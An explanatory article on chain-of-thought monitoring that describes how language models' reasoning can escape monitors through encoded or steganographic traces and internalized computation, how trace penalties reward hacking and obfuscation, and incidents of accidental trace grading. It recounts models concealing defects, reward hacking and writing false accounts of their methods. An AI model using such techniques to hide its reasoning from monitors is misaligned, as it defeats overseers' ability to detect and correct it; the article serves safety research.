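# Encoded reasoning and internalized computation: two ways a language model's reasoning can escape a chain-of-thought monitor

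## What a monitor can see of a model's reasoning

A chain of thought (CoT), or trace, is the text that a large language model writes while it works towards an answer or an action. Writing out intermediate steps makes these models better at hard problems, and since 2024 developers have trained "reasoning models" to do this at length before replying. Most of the text is ordinary language, so people and other programs can read it. A CoT monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads the trace along with the model's actions and flags signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a coding test.

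Reading the trace can help a monitor a great deal. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studies models that try to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Access to the trace raised the monitors' catch rate by more than 50 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5. The gain was much smaller for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because METR had only summaries of its traces or because monitors caught that model very often anyway.

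Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on the relevant reasoning being in the text, in a form the monitor understands. Reasoning can escape the monitor in two ways. In *encoded reasoning*, the model still works step by step in the text, but in a form the monitor does not understand. In *internalized computation*, the model does the work in its activations and writes no intermediate results. The monitor may report nothing suspicious in either case, but the evidence is in the text in the first case and inside the network in the second. How much reasoning a model can do in either way depends on how information moves through the network.

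### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Nearly all leading models use the transformer architecture, which gives each token a position in the sequence and a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, usually dozens, and each layer computes a new vector from the previous one. These vectors are called the model's activations.

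Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier positions, and another calculation then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. That completes a forward pass. The software adds the new token to the end of the text, and the next pass starts again from the first layer.

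This wiring limits where information can travel. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, draw the layers running upwards and the positions running to the right, with activations carrying results up and to the right but never down. A result computed at layer 30 can reach layer 31 at any later position, but it can reach layer 5 only if the model puts it into a token. With a vocabulary of 150,000 entries, a token holds only about 17 bits, while the vector that produced it contains thousands of numbers.

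Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer an analogy. A person sits in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, loses all memory every ten seconds, and may add one word to the board before each reset. Whatever the person needs later has to go on the board. In symbols, if $S_0$ is the user's input, $\mathcal{M}$ is one pass of the network (including the draw) and $\oplus$ means "append", then

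$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k).$$

Only the token sequence $S_k$ persists from one pass to the next. Real implementations do keep old activations in a key-value cache, but only to avoid recomputing them from the tokens.

The text so far determines the model's activations, but it doesn't have to state what they contain. A network can work out a fact in the activations above a word that doesn't express it, and a later position can pick up the fact through attention. The text can therefore leave out some of the model's reasoning. The architecture does limit how long a chain of dependent steps can get before the model has to write part of it down.

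### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) bases its case for monitoring on that limit. It is a position paper by around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere.

A network can do independent pieces of work side by side, such as adding up forty separate restaurant bills, but in serial work each step needs the result of the step before. Each layer can add only a little to a serial chain, and the number of layers is fixed, so a single pass can complete only a chain of limited length. Extra positions don't raise this limit, because a later position can use a result from layer 30 only in the layers above 30, and the earlier position had just as many layers left. To extend the chain further, the model has to write something down as a token and read it back in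 at the first layer, so any long enough serial chain must pass through the trace.

Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that a transformer has to use its trace as working memory on hard enough tasks, and that humans can, by default, understand what it writes there. They call this the externalized reasoning property. The claim about working memory is based on the architecture, while the much weaker claim about understanding is based on how developers train the models.

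The architecture doesn't require the words in a chain of thought to mean what they mean to a reader. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, with each entry depending on earlier ones. A procedure that adds ten to every entry before writing it down, and subtracts ten before using it, writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and works just as well. Korbak and colleagues still expect models to write readably, because models first learn to predict human text and so acquire a strong habit of using words as humans do. Reinforcement learning, a later training stage, rewards correct final answers rather than legible steps. Korbak and colleagues list drift away from readable English under heavier reinforcement learning as one of the ways monitoring could stop working.

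The architecture could also change. If developers run the same layers several times for each token (recurrent depth, or a "looped" transformer), the model takes more serial steps per token, and a monitor can't read the added steps. If they feed the top layer's vector back into the bottom layer instead of sampling a token, the model passes information down without writing text, and the limit on serial steps grows with each such pass. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that the longest unwritten chain of computation in open-weight models has grown only slowly in recent years. They expect growth to stay slow under ordinary scaling, but expect a switch to reasoning in vectors to lengthen the chain enormously. In *Loss of oversight*, a 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, experts disagree about whether such architectures will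 become dominant.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its model card reports "a substantial decrease" in CoT monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Press reports suggested that Astra is a looped transformer, but Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) treats the claims about its architecture as rumours. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and an author of the 2025 position paper, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think the depth could still have doubled or tripled relative to the models just before Astra, and they say the cause of the decrease in monitorability is unclear. If Pachocki's figure is right, the serial argument still applies to Astra, though Astra may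 be able to do longer tasks without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could.

The argument also makes two assumptions about the misbehaviour itself. The first is that the gravest harms, such as a model copying its own weights out of its developer's control, take enough planning to need a trace. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely but call it an open question, since some dangerous actions need little thought. The second is that the incriminating part of the reasoning appears in the trace. The argument shows only that *some* of the reasoning on a hard task appears there, and the incriminating part could be short enough to stay in the activations while the trace contains only innocent work.

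### Traces a model needs and traces it does not

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning. It may be unable to do the task otherwise (necessity), or it may merely tend to reason this way (propensity). The tendency is useful to a monitor while it lasts, but training can weaken it, and so can the model's awareness that someone is reading its reasoning.

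In 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew a related distinction between a trace that a model needs to reach its answer and one that rationalizes an answer the network has already computed. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) bases a two-part safety argument on this distinction. A developer would show first that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without its trace, and then that the monitor catches dangerous reasoning whenever the model relies on the trace. The trace need not be a complete or accurate account of the model's reasoning, as long as the model cannot do the dangerous part elsewhere.

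Emmons and colleagues held that traces become monitorable once they are necessary, and in their own tests models struggled to evade monitors under that condition. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that this is too generous. They gave language models hard classification problems, among them diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's record, and counted the trace as necessary where the model's chance of giving the target answer without one was below 1 percent. Then they removed single facts from the record, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis. If $p_1$ is its success rate with the fact and $p_0$ its rate without, then at least

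$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of its correct answers must have depended on the fact. With success rates of 50 and 40 percent, for example, that would be one in five. On the medical task, sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers with a necessary trace and another clinical attribute at least 24 percent. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

These traces were not rationalizations, because the model could not have given the answers without them. But a model can need a trace to reach its answer without needing it for every influence on that answer. For example, it might have to write out a conversion of laboratory values, then let the patient's sex sway its answer in a single pass. The influence of the patient's sex would be omitted reasoning, which affects the output but does not appear in the trace in any form. Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish levels of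 necessity. At the strictest level, the model needs many consecutive passes devoted mainly to what the monitor is looking for. They hypothesize that the trace becomes monitorable only at this level, and only if the run of passes is long enough. Even then, they allow exceptions for models that are trained against a monitor, control their traces well or write illegibly.

The experiments used harmless tasks and fairly small open models, so they don't measure how often a frontier model's misbehaviour would escape a monitor in this way. They do show that anyone using a monitor has to ask exactly what the trace is necessary for.

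### One task, three ways to solve it

A toy problem illustrates the two routes. A switch starts off. The model receives 24 instructions, each either "keep" or "flip", and must report whether the switch ends on or off. Suppose the list begins flip, keep, flip, flip, keep, flip and contains 13 flips in all, so the switch ends on. The table shows the first six steps of two possible traces.

| Instruction | Position afterwards | Plain trace | Encoded trace |
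|---|---|---|---|
| 1, flip | on | flip, so on | 1: flip. |
| 2, keep | on | keep, so on | 2: keep. |
| 3, flip | off | flip, so off | 3: flip |
| 4, flip | on | flip, so on | 4: flip. |
| 5, keep | on | keep, so on | 5: keep. |
| 6, flip | off | flip, so off | 6: flip |

In the plain trace, the model writes each position in words. Each step needs only the last position and the next instruction, which is very little work for one pass. An observer can check all 24 steps, find the first mistake, if any, and see where the final answer came from.

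The encoded trace runs the same procedure. A line ends with a full stop when the switch is on and without one when it is off, and the model reads the last line's ending before it writes the next. A monitor that reads for meaning would see a copy of the question with careless punctuation. But the trace records every position of the switch, and an observer who compared the line endings with the correct positions would find that all 24 match. This would happen by chance in about one in eight million traces, allowing for either meaning of the full stop. The match alone would not prove that the model *uses* the full stops, since it could be tracking the switch internally and producing them as a by-product. A more informative test is to delete the full stop after line 12 and let the model continue from there. If the model relies on the full stops, its final answer should change from on to off.

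In the third solution, the model writes "on" immediately, with no trace. A single pass could handle the 24 dependent steps because this task has a shortcut. Two neighbouring instructions combine into one (two flips make a keep), and a network can combine many pairs at once, so 24 instructions shrink to 12, then 6, 3, 2 and 1. These five rounds could fit in a stack of dozens of layers, if training has taught the network to do them. The serial argument therefore does not show that a model must write out its steps here. It applies to tasks without such a shortcut, or to lists too long even for the shortcut.

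The third solution has no reasoning text to decode or edit, so an observer can examine at most the question, the answer and the network's activations. A correct answer shows that the work happened somewhere, but not whether the network combined pairs, counted flips or guessed well. A developer can record the activations and try to read the switch's position from them, but a customer who sees only the model's output cannot.

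An observer cannot tell which case they are looking at just from the presence of written text. A model could find the answer internally and then write out all 24 positions in plain English as a rationalization. That trace would be identical to the plain one, and an observer could tell them apart only by changing the text or looking inside the network. A model could also write unrelated sentences and use the extra token positions for internal work, in which case the computation is internalized however long the trace is. A model might also combine written and internal reasoning, writing out every sixth position and working out the five in between in its activations.

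### What "steganographic" means in different papers

Steganography usually means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. The full stops fit that description because they sit in text that seems only to repeat the question. They are an example of *steganographic reasoning*, a special case of encoded reasoning. *Steganographic messaging* is a different skill, in which the model hides a value it already knows, such as a password, in innocent-looking text without using that text to compute anything.

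Papers define these terms differently. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) calls a trace steganographic when the monitor cannot detect the reasoning and the model uses specific tokens in the trace to solve the task. This definition does not require the trace to look innocent. In one of the paper's tasks, which closely resembles the switch problem, a model tracks a coin through a series of flips while training penalizes the words "Heads" and "Tails", and it learns to write "R" and "L" instead. The paper calls this steganographic, but it is encoded reasoning in the wider sense, since the trace does not appear to be about another subject. Schulz uses "encoded reasoning" for the wider category and divides it into three kinds: steganography, gradual linguistic drift, and reasoning too alien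 for a human reader to follow.

Skaf and colleagues also define hidden reasoning relative to a particular monitor. In the coin task, their monitor only checked for forbidden strings, so it didn't flag "R" and "L". A language model that read the same trace alongside the question might well work out what the letters stood for.

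## How penalizing visible reasoning changes what training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Models sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers. If the model writes this plan in its trace, a CoT monitor can flag the attempt, and the developer's obvious next step is to subtract points from flagged attempts.

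### A worked example

Suppose the developer scores each attempt with

$$R = R_{\text{task}}(\text{action}) - \lambda \, m(\text{trace}).$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the score for the action itself, $m$ is 1 if the monitor flags the trace and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. A successful cheat earns a task score of 1. Honest work earns 0.2 on average, as it would if the model solved one problem in five.

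| Behaviour | Reward | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, no flag | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cheating, flagged | 1 − λ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cheating, not flagged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 0.5, open cheating still earns more reward than honest work. They earn the same at 0.8, and honest work earns more at 0.9. But cheating that the monitor doesn't flag earns 1 at every setting, so it earns the most whenever λ is above zero. Raising the penalty further lowers the reward for open cheating but still leaves unflagged cheating 0.8 ahead of honest work.

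Real monitors make mistakes in both directions. If the monitor flags a cheating trace with probability $q$ and an honest one with probability $f$, cheating earns $1 - \lambda q$ on average and honest work earns $0.2 - \lambda f$. Honesty comes out ahead only when

$$\lambda (q - f) > 0.8.$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, any penalty above 1 is enough. If the model's traces become harder to read and $q$ drops to 0.3, the penalty has to exceed 4, and if $q$ drops to $f$, no penalty is large enough. Training can also reinforce small steps towards obscurity, because each reduction of 0.1 in $q$ adds $0.1\lambda$ to expected reward. A larger penalty increases the reward for each step.

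Training can only reinforce behaviour that the model produces, so how common each behaviour is affects which one spreads first. In a batch of 100 attempts at λ = 0.9, with 60 open cheats, 39 honest tries and one cheat that the monitor misses, the average reward is 0.148. In simple forms of reinforcement learning, each attempt makes its own behaviour more or less likely in proportion to how far its reward is from the average. An open cheat is 0.048 below the average, an honest try is 0.052 above it, and the unflagged cheat is 0.852 above it. Together, the honest tries have more than twice the effect of the unflagged cheat, so honesty spreads at first, and a developer who stopped checking at this stage would conclude that the penalty had worked. Once most attempts are honest, though, the average is about 0.2, so honest tries are barely reinforced, while every unflagged cheat is 0.8 above the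 average.

### Why the reward does not select a route

A model could meet the condition $m = 0$ in several different ways. It could leave a short decision to cheat out of an otherwise ordinary trace (omission). It could write out a longer plan in a code the monitor doesn't understand, or work through that plan in its activations. It could also write a false account of what it did. If the same cheat succeeds, the formula gives each of these a reward of 1.

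Other factors must determine whether training favours coded or unwritten plans. One may be how often the model already uses each before the penalty is introduced, since common behaviour gets reinforced sooner. Another may be how well the cheat works with each. If a coded plan succeeds 95 percent of the time and an unwritten plan only 60 percent, the average rewards are 0.95 and 0.6, and training will tend to favour the code. That difference comes from $R_{\text{task}}$, and it would disappear for a cheat so simple that the model needs no plan. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which is the kind of measurement needed here.

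Setting λ to zero removes the bonus for avoiding flags, but it doesn't reward clear writing. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) studies reinforcement learning in which a program checks the final answer. It proves that this training permits unlimited drift away from ordinary language, while supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, does not. In its experiments, drift appeared when the model had to learn reasoning that developers could not simply elicit from the base model. The paper also proves that constraining the drift constrains the expected reward. So a developer who doesn't penalize traces may still get oddly worded ones, and requiring readable traces may reduce performance.

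### Penalties applied directly to the trace

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known experiments on such penalties in March 2025. Their conclusions, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, are similar to those of the worked example. They found that training a model's trace to meet a criterion, such as containing no thoughts about reward hacking, may improve performance in the short run, but it does not eliminate all of the misbehaviour and can cause the model to hide its intent. They recommended that developers of frontier reasoning models put no strong optimization pressure on traces and leave them "unrestricted for monitoring".

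Skaf and colleagues' coin-tracking model switched to other letters under a similar ban. They interpret the earlier work the same way, as showing that if training bans mentioning a particular reward hack, the model obscures the reasoning behind that hack.

The model in the OpenAI experiment could have omitted its plan from the chain of thought, encoded it there, or worked it out in its activations. All three would lead to fewer flags and continued cheating, so the result does not show which one happened. If the cheat takes only a step or two, omission is enough to explain the result, and the experiment is then weak evidence that penalties can produce long stretches of hidden computation.

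Monitors inside the training loop have the same problem when they read whole attempts, including the actions. Hu, Ward and colleagues point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026) that a monitor that is useful early in training may later fail to detect cheating, because training reinforces whatever the monitor gets wrong. Models have learned hacks too subtle for a language-model judge to catch, and in other cases have impersonated the judge.

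Hu and colleagues propose an alternative, GRAFT, that drops the penalty. When the monitor flags an attempt, GRAFT confines what the model learns from it to a designated set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. An unflagged cheat then gets no more reward than a flagged one, so the incentive shown in the table is gone. Removing the parameters also prevented some hacks that the monitors could not detect. The tests used only small models and simple monitors, so it's an open question whether the learning would stay confined in a large model with many ways to cheat.

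### When the grader sees only the output

Training can suppress information in the trace even when graders see and reward only the model's final output. *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note from the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers, found this effect in toy environments. Penalizing some property of the output also suppressed that property in the trace, even when it was relevant to completing the task. A follow-up preprint from the same programme, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, explains why and tests two remedies.

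The explanation comes from the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. Write $x$ for the prompt, $c$ for the trace and $y$ for the output. The model produces the trace with probability $\pi(c \mid x)$ and then the output with probability $\pi(y \mid c, x)$. A standard policy-gradient update, which shifts the model's parameters towards better-rewarded behaviour, moves them in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ R(y) \, \big( \nabla \log \pi(c \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y \mid c, x) \big) \big],$$

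where $R(y) = R_{\text{task}}(y) - \lambda \, m(y)$. The grader has looked only at $y$, but its score multiplies both terms.

The term with $\pi(c \mid x)$ makes a trace more likely if a well-scoring output followed it. The trace influences the output, so an innocent-looking trace tends to lead to an innocent-looking output, and the update reinforces both. The preprint calls this *conditional feedback spillover*. The term with $\pi(y \mid c, x)$ concerns only the output, but the same parameters produce the trace, so training the model to write innocent-looking outputs can also make its traces look innocent. This is *parametric feedback spillover*.

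Developers can address conditional spillover with "reward targeting", which removes the output penalty from the trace's reward, so that the trace is still rewarded for solving the task but not for a clean-looking output. They can address parametric spillover with "mind and face", which uses one model to write the trace and another to write the output.

The preprint tests these ideas in three environments and averages the results of ten training runs per condition. A monitor also reads the trace in every case, but its verdict is never part of the reward.

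In a terminal task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to run a Python script to submit the answer to a puzzle. The answer was random, so the model could get it reliably only by reading the script that checked it. The penalty applied to outputs that mentioned the checking script, as detected by either a search for the word "verifier" or another language model. With either method, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning traces mentioned reading the script less often. Combining the two remedies eliminated the spillover and kept the reward high.

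In a question-answering task, the "correct" answer was chosen at random, and the still smaller Qwen3-4B received a hint that revealed it, such as a remark that a professor had confirmed it. Penalizing outputs that mentioned the hint also made the traces mention it much less often, though the model still took its answers from the hint. The remedies did badly here. Either one alone kept the hint visible in the traces but reduced the reward, and both together brought the reward close to zero.

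The remaining task was to factor the derivative of a polynomial, with a penalty for writing the expanded derivative in the output. The expanded form disappeared from both the outputs and the traces. A reader of the forum summary objected that the model hadn't hidden anything, because the bad behaviour was writing the expanded form and the model had stopped doing that. This was conceded in the reply. The task does show that a penalty on outputs can change how a model reasons in its trace, but it isn't an example of a model misbehaving out of view.

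That leaves two environments with real obfuscation, and both involve very little reasoning. Copying an answer from a script or a hint doesn't require a long chain of dependent steps, so the model could omit it from the trace and still give the same answer. According to the preprint, its results don't contradict earlier findings on traces that a model needs. It describes the obfuscation as omitted steps that the model didn't need to write down, and false statements, such as a claim to have used one method when the model had clearly used another. These omissions and false statements aren't a code, and they don't show that output penalties can push long computations into the activations. They could still make a monitor much less useful by hiding what it is meant to detect, such as a model taking its answer from the checking script.

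### Accidental grading at OpenAI

OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning traces while it trains reasoning models. In May 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally graded some, after a new automated system searched past training runs for such grading. This affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the small models GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5.

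SDP Noticias' *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos*, a Spanish-language news report, lists three kinds of error. Some graders saw the trace while judging whether an attempt was useful, which affected under 0.6 percent of samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking and under 1.5 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. Others penalized needless requests for confirmation. A third group, which affected under 0.3 percent of samples, penalized attempts in which a prompt injection (a malicious instruction planted in material the model reads) had succeeded. None of these graders was meant to penalize thoughts about cheating. In the formula, the penalty was whatever part of their scores depended on the trace, and its size was unknown.

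OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, saw a draft of the analysis and published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026). According to the review, OpenAI relied on two observations. Giving the graders access to the trace had no easily measured effect on the scores they awarded, and the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, with no effect on the monitorability score, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

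The score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. It multiplies the share of misbehaving cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. The score is a sensible summary of broad performance, but a change confined to a very rare kind of statement might not affect it.

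Redwood Research's main objection is that the model might learn to stop mentioning a misaligned goal, such as gaining power, while nothing else about its traces changed. This could happen if the model mentioned the goal in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts and the grader marked it down only in those. The review puts the affected share for GPT-5.4 Thinking at 1.5 percent, higher than the figure in the news report, so the relevant attempts would make up about 1.5 in 100,000 (the review prints ten times that, apparently by mistake). Neither of OpenAI's observations would reveal this change.

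The comparison of graders is also fairly coarse. OpenAI found that graders with access to the trace disagreed with graders without it about as often as graders without access disagreed with each other when their prompts were worded slightly differently. If wording alone produces disagreement in 3 percent of cases, an extra 1 percent due to the trace could go unnoticed. Even an effect that small could matter because the amount of training is so large. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. A 1 percent effect on 1.5 percent of attempts would then correspond to 1.5 billion tokens of training under full pressure.

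OpenAI ran experiments on how much pressure it takes to change a trace. All but one applied that pressure to more samples than the training of any of the released models had, and the trace properties they examined did not change substantially. The review calls this compelling for those properties, which included how confident the trace sounds. It doubts that the result carries over to rare admissions of bad motives, which might respond to training at a different speed.

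The review concludes that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80 percent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. It puts the chance that the grading taught these models to suppress mentions of misaligned goals or similarly worrying things at perhaps 3 percent. Even if it did, the trace would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage as it happened, and developers would mainly have lost early evidence that the model had bad goals. The review acknowledges that its verdict depends on some trust in OpenAI, and that a reader who assumed the company had selected its evidence to reassure would not find the published case convincing.

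OpenAI has since removed the traces from the affected reward calculations. In a post on 8 May 2026, OpenAI said it was improving its real-time detection of trace grading, its stress tests of monitorability and its internal checks.

### Accidental grading at Anthropic

Anthropic had made a similar disclosure a month earlier, involving a larger share of training. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that a technical error had let reward code see the model's traces in about 8 percent of reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases, the reward code included preference models, networks trained to predict which responses people would favour. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

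Anthropic doesn't know whether this changed the final model's reasoning much, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on the model's capacity for opaque reasoning or for keeping secrets. The report also mentions a milder exception to Anthropic's rule against training on monitored traces. Filters with access to traces had screened some of the older models' transcripts before Anthropic used them as training examples.

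Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes two earlier incidents. In Opus 4.6, a separate error exposed reasoning traces in fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of training. The Opus 4 incident seems to have happened because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid training against the chain of thought at all.

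The larger error should have been easy to find. In a random sample of 100 grader inputs, about eight would have contained a trace, and the chance of seeing none would have been roughly one in 4,000. The same audit would almost certainly have missed the error near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood Research suggests a test that works at scale, which is to change only the trace in an attempt and see whether the reward changes.

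The article's guess is that this kind of training mostly changes a model's tendency to write down reasoning it doesn't need to write down, and does less to improve its ability to think without writing. If so, the incidents produced far more omission than internalized computation, but no experiment on the affected models has tested this.

### Obfuscation without graded traces

Training could still shape either company's traces even if every grader worked as intended. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models write less of their reasoning in their traces than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents aren't the main reason. Claude models don't sharply separate the trace from the output and sometimes reason in the output, so ordinary training on outputs may shape both. This would be the same spillover as in the MATS experiments, but in a commercial model.

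OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of old ones. If the old models' reasoning traces leave things out, the new models may learn to do the same.

A model can learn to obfuscate its reasoning from documents about monitors. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reproduces an experiment in which a customer-support model, based on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects. Further documents described a CoT monitor and said that the model would be shut down if the monitor detected reasoning about concealment. The documents contained no examples of obfuscated reasoning, and no reward depended on the trace. The model still denied defects, but it wrote about its strategy less legibly. It denied the defect in 55.6 percent of conversations about a defective product. The monitor caught only 39.5 percent of those denials, so it missed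 a denial in about a third of these conversations.

The paper then reports training the same model for 700 more steps with a method designed to make traces more monitorable. The model disclosed defects more often, and the monitor caught a larger share of the remaining denials. This kind of obfuscation is therefore at least partly reversible in a model whose bad behaviour the experimenters had introduced and knew how to look for.

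Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how ordinary stages of development affect monitorability in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They measured how well models solve problems without a written trace and how well they follow instructions about what the trace contains. Better base models and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a trace, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control over the trace. The researchers acknowledge that both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

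According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests. Comparing two releases can't separate the effects of data, architecture and reinforcement learning, or show whether the reasoning that the monitor misses is encoded in the text or carried out in the activations.

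## Reasoning in a code that stays in the text

A code has to do the same job as the plain words it replaces, which is to carry a result from one forward pass to a later one. At each step, the model reads the last coded state, works out the next state and writes that in the code. Let $c_k$ be what the model writes at step $k$ and $x_k$ the next piece of the problem. If $D$ decodes a state, $f$ advances it and $E$ encodes the result, then

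$$c_k = E\big(f(D(c_{k-1}),\, x_k)\big).$$

In the switch problem, $D$ reads a full stop as "on", $f$ applies the next "keep" or "flip", and $E$ determines whether the new line gets a full stop. A model that reasons in plain English runs the same loop, but it has already learned $D$ and $E$ from an enormous amount of text. With an unfamiliar code, it has to learn a new $D$ and $E$ and fit them into the same stack of layers that computes $f$.

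The code does not have to record every state. Levy and colleagues describe a procedure for the Catalan numbers that computes two entries at a time, writes only the second, and recomputes the missing ones when it needs them. Someone who broke such a code would recover only half of the intermediate results and would still have to guess how the procedure got from one to the next.

### When the code does any work

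As with the full stops in the switch problem, the model may track each state in its activations and never read the code back, even when the trace decodes perfectly. If the model relies on the code, it does worse without it, and its later steps follow what the code contains even when the code is wrong.

It's hard to tell whether a model needs the code on a task it could solve anyway. In the switch problem, only the number of flips matters, so a network may be able to count them without writing anything. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, therefore also use a shell game, in which the order of the moves matters. A ball starts under one of five cups, and each move either shifts every cup along by one place or swaps two pairs of cups. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a network with a fixed number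 of layers can track the ball for only a limited number of moves without writing anything down. That limit could be above the ten moves in their experiment, so they also measure how well each model does when it answers immediately.

To test whether later steps depend on the code, they change one value in a model's own trace and let the model continue. In one case, they trained an open-weight Qwen model to add up nine numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 3, and to record each running total in the formatting of its answer. When they changed the first value, only 2.5 percent of the later values followed the error. This rose to 45 percent for an error in the fourth value, and to between 80 and 95 percent for errors after that. The model could apparently recompute the total over the first few numbers, so it relied much less on the first values it had written than on later ones.

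*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds a similar transition between tasks. Its experiments alter one written step, delete everything after it and make the model continue. The harder the task is for the model, the more the written reasoning constrains the answer. A model could therefore rely on a code for hard problems even if the code doesn't affect its answers to easy ones.

### Codes that a penalty produces

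Skaf and colleagues trained models on problems that call for written steps, and penalized strings that those steps normally contain. A post from the MATS programme, *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, describes the coin and multiplication experiments in detail. The model was Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, which is small, and its prompt did not ask for a code. A correct answer earned one point. A text search counted the banned strings in the trace, and a trace with $n$ of them lost

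$$1 - e^{-0.075n}$$

points. This curve rewards the model for finishing the job. Going from one banned string to none saves 0.072 points, about twenty times as much as going from 41 to 40.

In the coin task, the researchers also phased in the penalty. They applied none for the first ten training steps so that the model could learn the task. Then they penalized "Heads" and "Tails", and ten steps later they added "H" and "T". If the full penalty came too early, the model could shrink its reasoning to almost nothing and stop solving the problems. It then had neither a code nor a way to do the work internally.

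The table shows what the model wrote in place of the banned strings. The last row comes from a quick extra experiment in the post, on logic puzzles with invented words.

| Task | Banned strings | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Heads, Tails, H, T | S and D in several runs; P and D, R and L, or look-alike characters for H and T in one run each |
| Multiplication, first run | the asterisk | "times" |
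| Multiplication, second run | the asterisk, "x", "times", "by" and a few others | the typesetting command for a centred dot |
| Multiplication, third run | about 70 symbols and synonyms | a different asterisk character |
| Logic puzzles | "tumpus", "tumpuses" | "tumpsus" |

In one coin run, the model settled on three letters, apparently S for "same side as before", R for heads and L for tails. It got 98 percent of the answers right. To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers wrote the same first letter for every problem and let the model continue. Accuracy fell to 50 percent with S, 56 percent with R and 55 percent with L. Writing only the label "Flip 1:" did not change accuracy. If heads and tails are about equally common, a fixed first letter is right about half the time, and a wrong one makes every later state wrong. A model that relied completely on its letters would therefore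 score about 50 percent. The results are close to that, which is good evidence that the model was computing through the code.

Skaf and colleagues also found that when the banned strings were names, the model learned a general encoding scheme rather than a memorized list of substitutes, and applied it to names it had not seen in training. A developer who can penalize only known examples of some kind of misbehaviour might therefore teach the model to disguise related examples too.

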